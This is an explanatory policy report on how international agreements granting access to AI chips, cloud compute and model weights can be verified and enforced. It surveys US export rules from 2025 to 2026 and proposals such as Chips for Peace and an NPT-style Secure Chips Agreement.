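# Verifying and Enforcing International Agreements on Access to AI: Monitoring, Inspections, Penalties and Rewards

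## What an AI access agreement is and what has to be checked

Under an AI access agreement, a supplier provides a recipient with advanced computer chips, remote use of such chips, or finished AI models, on stated conditions. The supplier may be a government, a chipmaker or a cloud company, and the recipient may be another state or a firm. The agreement can sort recipients into access tiers, each with its own level of access and conditions, so that those who accept more conditions get more access. Governments have tried parts of this idea, mostly through export licences, but no two have yet signed an agreement that combines all the parts.

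Suppliers attach conditions because AI chips are general-purpose. The chips that run a hospital's diagnostic software can also train a model for an army, or for a buyer the supplier would have refused.

### Chips, compute and models

An AI chip is a processor for AI calculations, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Its computing power is usually compared with that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and an "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one H100. "Compute" means computing power, or the amount of calculation someone does with it. That amount is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOPs a second.

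An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of such models, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. Training sets the weights. The computer feeds the model an example, measures how far its output was from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one such process from start to finish. If 10,000 H100s work for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, the run uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

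Running a model differs from training it in that the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, although serving millions of users can also take a whole data centre. The same chips do both jobs. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without having trained it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

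### What a supplier can take back

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) divides what a country might share into resources for developing AI, access to AI systems, and profits. Access agreements cover the first two. A supplier can share resources either by shipping chips abroad or by renting out chips that stay where they are.

Rented access to chips is the easiest kind to withdraw. Remote access means using chips in another place over a network, usually through a cloud provider. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers it more than sufficient for training frontier models, the most capable of their day; it is insufficient for uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the chips on site. The provider keeps the machines and can close an account the same day, but a customer who has already trained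 a model and downloaded the weights still has them. A supplier government also has less control when the data centre is in a third country. Tan's example is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Washington could stop such a rental by attaching conditions to the chips' export licence.

Shipped chips are harder to recall. The supplier can refuse repairs, software updates and further deliveries, but the chips go on working. Engineers have suggested remedies such as built-in off-switches (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025) and firmware that lets a chip run only while it holds a current licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill-switches and three include this kind of licensing. A supplier cannot count on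 either for chips already sold without them.

However, chips lose relative value after they are shipped. The compute required for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. At that pace, a stock of chips just large enough to train a leading model today would provide a sixteenth of the compute needed to train one two years from now. Stopping deliveries therefore sets the recipient back, even though it keeps the chips it already has.

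A supplier that keeps a model's weights and lets the recipient send questions over a network can end the service at will, but one that hands over the weights has no way to get them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A private transfer is only a little better. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which proposes locking models with an access key, describes the same problem in commercial licensing, where a dishonest customer keeps running a licensed model, resells it, or builds it into other products at full quality.

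### Why so few firms can supply the chips

A company, most often Nvidia, designs the circuit. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints it onto silicon wafers using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that exchange data with the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package using a technique called CoWoS.

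Each of these steps depends on very few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent. Three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 fabrication plants needed for AI chip production.

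Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration across the whole supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a single seller scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 because ASML is the only seller, so a chipmaker that cannot buy from it has no alternative. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, so a customer turned away by one company can try several others. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150.

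Packaging and memory are in shorter supply than processors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output. A state that switched a factory from phone chips to AI chips would still lack the packaging and memory.

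The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States has Nvidia and Micron. Each of these governments has leverage because it can refuse an export licence for something that no one else sells. Akimitsu adds that the danger for the buyer is losing the input altogether, since each input is such a small part of the final cost that a higher price would barely matter. Data and algorithms don't give governments comparable leverage, because anyone can copy them. Most later proposals build on the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) that compute is detectable, a supplier can exclude people from it, it can be counted, and very few firms produce it.

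The leverage has limits, partly because the dependence is mutual. When the United States widened its export controls in 2025, China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and both sides then agreed to a one-year truce. According to Tan, China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets.

The concentration may also not last, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that schemes that rely on it have a limited window. The length of that window is uncertain and differs by component. In October 2026 China's CXMT was preparing to start limited production of an advanced type of memory, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that a month later no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Lithography looks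 much further off. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) takes the late 2030s as its anchor for commercial-scale production, based on how long ASML needed. It allows that Chinese firms might be quicker, because they can study ASML's path and have heavy state support.

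The suppliers' leverage is already weaker for models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a recipient that refuses every condition can still download a model fairly close to the frontier.

### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance means that the recipient keeps its promises, whether or not anyone knows. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether the recipient is complying. Enforcement means anything the supplier or others do to prevent, stop or respond to a violation.

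Any of these can fail while the others hold. A recipient may comply fully but be unable to prove it without exposing military work. A supplier may have excellent evidence of a violation and do nothing because the violator is an ally or a large customer. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only detection, which is a reasonable scope for a technical study, but a supplier also needs to know what response would deter violations, and the paper leaves that open.

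*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the party under examination the Prover and the party examining it the Verifier. The Verifier can collect some evidence alone, from satellites or spies, but needs the Prover's help to get the rest. An honest Prover has reason to help, because a recipient that can show it has complied has a better claim to further deliveries. Harack and colleagues rate the sharing of AI chips as verifiable today, provided the sending state finds the remaining risk of misuse tolerable. Technical measurements alone cannot settle whether that risk is tolerable, because that is a political judgement.

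### An invented agreement

The agreement below is fictional and uses round numbers. In it, a supplier government offers a recipient country three tiers of access, each of which includes everything in the tier above it.

| Tier | What the recipient receives | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Rental tier | Remote use of up to 5,000 H100-equivalents in the supplier's own data centres | To name every user, not to sublet, and not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP without consent |
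| Chip tier | Up to 50,000 H100-equivalents, shipped to two listed data centres | To keep the chips in those buildings, to declare every other AI chip in the country, and to admit inspectors and their instruments |
| Model tier | The weights of one of the supplier's advanced models, to run in the listed data centres | To let no copy leave, and not to train other models on its outputs |

The training limit is plausible because four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The limit applies in every tier and covers all the recipient's chips, wherever they came from.

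The recipient moves up a tier after two years without a violation. This is a positive incentive, a benefit that the supplier gives only for compliance. Violations bring stepped penalties, which are harsher when the violation is more serious, more certain or repeated. A late declaration leads to a warning, a missing batch of chips halts deliveries, and passing on the model ends all access.

To apply any of this, the supplier needs answers to four questions. One is where the declared chips are. The recipient has listed 50,000 of them in two buildings, and an official or a contractor could sell a few hundred across the border. This is called diversion, which means moving a chip to a place, user or use that its export terms do not allow. Diversion is hardly a risk in the rental tier, because the chips never leave the supplier.

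The verifier must also check what the declared chips are doing, because a chip can be where it was declared to be and still be used for prohibited work. At 40 per cent of top speed, 50,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^25 operations in about six days, and a yearly inspection would very likely miss it. The verifier has to distinguish training a model from running one and estimate the size of a training run, preferably without reading the recipient's private data.

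The verifier also has to establish that the recipient has no undeclared chips. The recipient could keep every promise about the two listed buildings and still train a forbidden model in a third, on chips it bought through middlemen or made domestically. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of hardware verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. If it fails, inspectors can monitor only the chips the recipient has declared.

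That analysis covers only hardware. At the model tier, inspectors also have to check whether anyone has passed the model on, which they can't do by counting chips. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors who find the weights where they belong still don't know whether copies exist elsewhere. A cheat doesn't always need the file, either. In distillation, someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first, and the second gains some of the first one's abilities.

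People who agree on these questions still disagree about what a supplier should do. Some would reward compliance with access, because they think a recipient will keep its promises if its chip supply depends on doing so. Others would deny advanced AI to states they do not trust and punish anyone who evades the restrictions, because a supplier can never take back much of what it hands over. A third group distrusts monitored access, because the monitoring may miss the violations that matter or give the supplier too much power over the recipient.

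## Access schemes that governments have tried

The United States has run almost every access scheme so far, mainly through export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants these licences. Each one is a small access agreement. The exporter names the buyer and the intended use, the government attaches conditions, and a buyer who breaks them risks losing the next shipment.

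### The Diffusion Rule

The scheme closest to a system of access tiers was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Issued that January, in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have put every country in one of three tiers. Buyers in the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies, could get advanced chips with few limits. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and the bureau meant to refuse nearly all applications to export chips there. Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, and each had a cap on the advanced chips it could import.

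Each country's cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. Nvidia gives the H100's speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800.

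A middle-tier country could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Its companies could also apply to become validated end users, which the bureau approved once, in advance, instead of licensing each purchase. A validated company from the middle tier could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. A validated company from the top tier could install chips almost anywhere if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. Small buyers needed no individual licence for up to about 1,700 H100s a year. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025) describes the bargain as access to large clusters and the best models for those willing to accept safety and security conditions.

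The validated companies would have done most of the checking themselves. They would have had to secure their buildings and networks, report regularly on their chips, and agree to visits from American officials. A company that failed to do so could have lost its status, and with it the right to buy chips without a licence for each order. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the security duties were to start on 15 January 2026, eight months after most of the rule's other provisions.

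The rule also covered model weights, which American export law had not controlled before. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for the top tier. Weights that anyone could already download were exempt.

The Diffusion Rule was never put into practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies, and describes a year and a half of confusion afterwards about which parts still applied. On 19 November 2026 the bureau formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on weights. It kept the worldwide reach of an older provision on chips made abroad with American technology,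 which gives the US government some authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Because the rule's detailed design was never tested, nobody knows whether a doubled cap would have persuaded a government to tighten its own controls, or whether the bureau could have handled the reports.

### Separate bargains in the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with country-by-country negotiations. In the same week of May 2025, the president visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, announcing large AI projects in both. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of these would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. G42's share alone would have been about 100,000 chips a year, whereas the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed the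 whole country about 50,000 H100s over three years.

In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to tighten its rules against diversion. The first promise is easy to verify because data centres are visible, but the second is much harder because a government can pass a strict law and then enforce it weakly.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips and plans for several hundred thousand over five years. Licences took longer, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement what the companies had to report or what would count as a breach.

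Selling chips in batches preserves the supplier's leverage, because a company that has 35,000 chips and hopes for hundreds of thousands has a strong reason to avoid violations. The legal basis for this is still in place. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that contains both Gulf states.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes sales of American AI to other countries. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports the selected packages with financing and diplomacy. This support adds a reward for choosing American technology, but the licensing office still checks that the packages comply with ordinary export controls.

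### H200 chips for China

China was in the Diffusion Rule's bottom tier, so a scheme for selling it advanced chips was a sharper change of policy. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously refused applications to export these chips by default, but it now promised to judge each on its merits if the exporter met a list of conditions.

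Two of the conditions require the chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and to exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the H100's processing speed but more and faster memory, passes both tests easily. AMD's MI325X, the other chip named in the rule, passes narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 fails because its TPP is about 36,000.

Another condition caps exports of each chip model to China and Macau at half the total processing power of that model that the maker has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. The count starts when the model first went on sale, so a chip that has sold for years in the United States has a larger allowance than a new one. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay any American order.

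The remaining conditions concern the customer, who may not be a military or weapons user or let one use the chips remotely. The exporter must submit the customer's screening procedures, a description of its physical security, and a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. A customer that rents out the chips must also promise not to pass model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless the bureau agrees. The clause depends on this promise, which the bureau receives only through the exporter. Now that the Diffusion Rule's control on weights is gone, the clause is one of the few American attempts to control who receives a model after it is trained.

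An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a sample, and because it handles the chips and chooses the sample itself, the test is a good check on whether the chips match their description. The test provides no evidence about what happens afterwards. For that, the bureau depends on documents from the customer, although it promises to confirm the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule does not require a Chinese customer to admit inspectors or install instruments. It also sets no penalties for a customer that breaks its promises, which leaves the ordinary penalties of export law and the refusal of later licences.

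The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the U.S. government approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell the same number to DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary.

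The disclosure caused an argument about the customer screening. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD all received approvals, although all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That list is legally separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rule, but they do show that two parts of one government can reach different conclusions about the same company. There are also doubts about how carefully the bureau reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The government also had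 a financial interest in the sales, because the chips travelled through the United States so that it could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Few of these approvals had led to deliveries by the summer. The committee's records, dated 11 May, carry the status "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the reason was that Chinese importers also needed permission from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay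 outside mainland China.

Sales then picked up but stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

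The Chinese import permits may offer the most useful lesson here for anyone designing an access agreement. A supplier can use chips as a reward only if the recipient's government wants its companies to have them, and the Chinese government was at best half-willing.

### Remote access and the risk of diversion

The January rule controlled chips that went to China. A Chinese company could still rent chips outside China, because the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers who could not have received the same chips.

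The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt.

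"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s (at about 15,800 TPP each) or about 330 of the faster B200s. At 40 per cent of top speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the training limit in the invented agreement of the previous section. The threshold is therefore low enough that a customer just below it could not train a leading model. INF Tech, the Shanghai company that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, would have been at roughly seven times the threshold if its chips performed like B200s.

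The count covers a single data centre, or several that are linked and work together. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s in each of four unconnected data centres might therefore stay below the threshold at each one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked. It could run copies of a finished model without connecting them, so the rule is likely to restrict training more than use.

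The rule also applies after chips are sold, so a data centre that starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it bought its chips years earlier. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster says the bureau's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements are contestable.

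A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chips sold to a Malaysian cloud company therefore need a licence, while those sold to an American competitor in Malaysia can be exempt, regardless of either company's compliance record. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a design falls outside the controls.

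Businesses do most of the checking. Exporters, factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners, and the licence requirement depends on what they know. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. But a shell company with convincing papers can still deceive an honest seller. The bureau would then need evidence from another source, such as the location checks that Congress has considered in the Chip Security Act.

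The November rule's penalties go further than those of the earlier rules because they threaten governments as well as companies. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips, or lower their standing in the export control system. It may also blacklist the people and companies involved. These measures differ greatly in severity, as stepped penalties must, but the bureau does not say which conduct would lead to which measure. The Indonesian or Brazilian government, for example, cannot tell how much enforcement would be enough to avoid punishment.

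The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is also unusual. Within two years, American policy had gone from worldwide caps, through bargains and case-by-case sales, to new restrictions. A recipient deciding whether to accept conditions has to consider whether the offer will still stand after the officials who made it leave office.

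### Access to finished models

The government's control over models has been less formal. In June 2026 a US order cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The government later lifted the order. Carrying it out didn't require locating chips or inspecting buildings, because Anthropic held the weights of both models.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relates a CNBC report that by July the government had to approve who received the most sensitive models. CNBC based the report on two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners for its Mythos cybersecurity model itself, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

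If the sources are right, the government picks the recipients in this scheme and the developer runs the service. Such a scheme is easy to enforce, but outsiders know very little about the criteria. A company or foreign government can't earn access by meeting unpublished conditions, so the scheme does little to encourage good conduct, even if it keeps a dangerous model away from the wrong people.

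### Talks between Washington and Beijing

All the schemes so far are American rules or bargains in which the United States is the supplier. The US talks with China come closest to an arrangement between equals. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel lets one government quickly warn or question the other, which could help clear up a suspected violation, but only if the two governments have already made a commitment that covers the conduct in question.

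Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to establish how an army makes its decisions. Neither side has announced any exchange of chips or models for verified limits.

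The table sets out what each scheme offers, who checks the conditions and what a violator stands to lose.

| Scheme | Reward | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | A doubled cap for cooperating governments; larger purchases for validated companies | Company reports and visits by American officials | Loss of validated status |
| Gulf deals | Chips in batches, with the prospect of more | Security and reporting requirements, with few published details | Refusal of further licences |
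| American AI Exports Program | Help with financing and diplomacy | Ordinary export licensing | Ordinary export penalties |
| H200 rule for China | Case-by-case review instead of presumed refusal | Laboratory tests before export; customer documents afterwards | Refusal of further licences; ordinary export penalties |
| November 2026 rule | Exemption for companies with American headquarters | Sellers and data centres investigate customers | Export restrictions and blacklisting; trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion |
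| White House approval of model recipients | Early access to restricted models | The developer, which runs the service | Loss of access |
| US-China talks | None announced | None announced | None announced |

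## The case for rewarding compliance with access

The schemes now in force have no published terms under which a government can earn more chips. Several researchers think suppliers should offer such terms openly. They argue that a government that merely fears punishment has no reason to help anyone catch it breaking the rules. If it can expect new chips every year as long as it shows it has kept its promises, it has reason to keep good records, admit inspectors and police its own companies.

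### Proposals for trading access for safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted the peaceful uses of nuclear technology alongside efforts to limit its dangers. Members of the proposed group, led by the United States and its democratic allies, would commit to regulating advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from undercutting them, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate a country for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop it from getting the same chips by staying outside. O'Keefe presents this as a fair deal, in which countries become safer together and still profit from AI.

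O'Keefe would largely let recipients choose their benefits, which might include subsidised use of the best models, reserved computing capacity, help adapting models to local needs, or cash. The offer would have to be generous, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Each government would apply the common standards to its own companies, and visiting experts and other members would check its work. A member that fell short would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. He admits that this approach would work better for private AI developers than for government projects, since a state may be reluctant to regulate itself strictly.

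*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement with a narrower purpose. An international AI agency would set safety standards and judge whether each country's regulation met them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could correct the problem and ask for another assessment.

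Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Suppliers give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and inspectors audit a random sample of suppliers.
3. New chips carry security features, such as location checks or a licence that the supplier can decline to renew.
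4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part.

The sequence is sensible because a supplier that does not know where its chips go cannot keep them from non-members. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Suppliers would have their own reasons to join. Belfield expects them to fear a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. Such a country would endanger its neighbours and take business from companies that follow the rules.

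Clare and colleagues describe compliance with safety standards as a collective action problem. All countries may gain from common standards, yet each may do better by ignoring them while the others comply. If access to AI depends on taking part, a country that ignores the standards loses that access. Clare and colleagues call this a "Grand Bargain" and think it could also make a race between rivals less intense, because a country that is sure of a share in the benefits loses less by coming second. However, in some models of AI races, certain kinds of sharing have the opposite effect. If the shared technology brings the trailing country close enough to win, it may join a race it would otherwise have sat out.

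*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its four drafters are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the treaty, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, and sales to anyone else would be denied by default. The drafters call the right to make and own chips a "positive incentive to join".

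This reward is smaller than the one O'Keefe has in mind. Members could use their chips to run existing models, but the treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers used for many of the leading models of 2025. A country that joined could therefore use AI but would give up the chance to lead in it. The reward is also smaller because non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the coalition stopped that too. In a separate essay on countries that stay out, MIRI proposes further inducements, including use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would provide technical help and pay part of the monitoring costs, which would burden small economies most.

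The proposals differ most over China. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He answers the charge that his plan is hostile by pointing out that the export controls of the time cut China off completely, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That defence is weaker since the American rule of January 2026, which lets approved Chinese companies buy H200s without admitting inspectors. A supplier that wanted inspections in return would now have to offer something better than the H200.

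### Rewards in arms control

Many arms control treaties rest on reciprocity, as these proposals do, though people often picture arms control as bans backed by threats. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. Each side's reward for complying was the other's restraint, which it stood to lose if it cheated.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to AI. States would build verification devices into many of their data-centre chips and use them to show one another that they were following agreed rules. The devices would not force states to comply, but a state that stopped complying would expect the others to retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too, which would leave everyone in more danger.

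Reciprocity works best between parties with something comparable to give up. A country without an advanced AI industry has no large training runs to suspend, so it can't put pressure on others by threatening to resume them. It also gains little directly when the United States and China limit theirs. A supplier that wants such a country to register its chips and admit inspectors therefore has to offer something else, and access to AI is the obvious choice.

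The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains a bargain of this type. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to exchanging equipment and knowledge for peaceful use. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to these countries unless IAEA safeguards apply. Belfield's agreement copies Article III almost directly, replacing uranium with chips.

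O'Keefe acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. This makes the chips a more attractive reward, since hospitals, banks and universities all want them. It also makes misuse harder to recognise, because forbidden and permitted activities run on the same machines.

### Who pays for a promise

The classic analysis of rewards in politics is Baldwin's *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). Baldwin, a political scientist, thought his colleagues had studied threats at length and almost ignored promises. He defines a reward relative to what the recipient expected. A $100 bonus rewards a worker who expected nothing but disappoints one who expected $200.

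By this definition, the same chip licence can be a reward in one country and a punishment in another. Poland, an ally that had been buying American chips freely, had reason to see the Diffusion Rule's cap as a loss, and even doubling the cap would have restored only part of what it had lost. A Chinese company that expected a refusal would see a licence for far fewer chips as a gain. Expectations also change with time. Baldwin writes, "Today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat". Once a country has received chips for three years, it counts on them, so a supplier that stops deliveries is punishing it.

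He also describes a less friendly way to create a reward, in which one person in a boat rocks it and offers to stop if the other will row. The MIRI treaty partly works this way. Among other things, members gain the freedom to own chips without facing a "protective response", which for outsiders could range from sanctions to sabotage and, in the extreme case, a military strike. For a country that had expected to own chips without interference, this offer is a threat.

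Baldwin's best-known point is that whoever makes a promise has to carry it out when it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. Suppose a supplier wants 100 countries to register their chips, and 90 would do so under either approach. If the supplier promised rewards, it would have to deliver 90 of them, but if it threatened penalties, it would have to impose only 10. Governments enforce ordinary laws with penalties because most people obey. Baldwin concludes that rewards make more sense where compliance is unlikely, which he thought was more common between countries than within them. He presented these points as hypotheses, and they apply imperfectly to chips.

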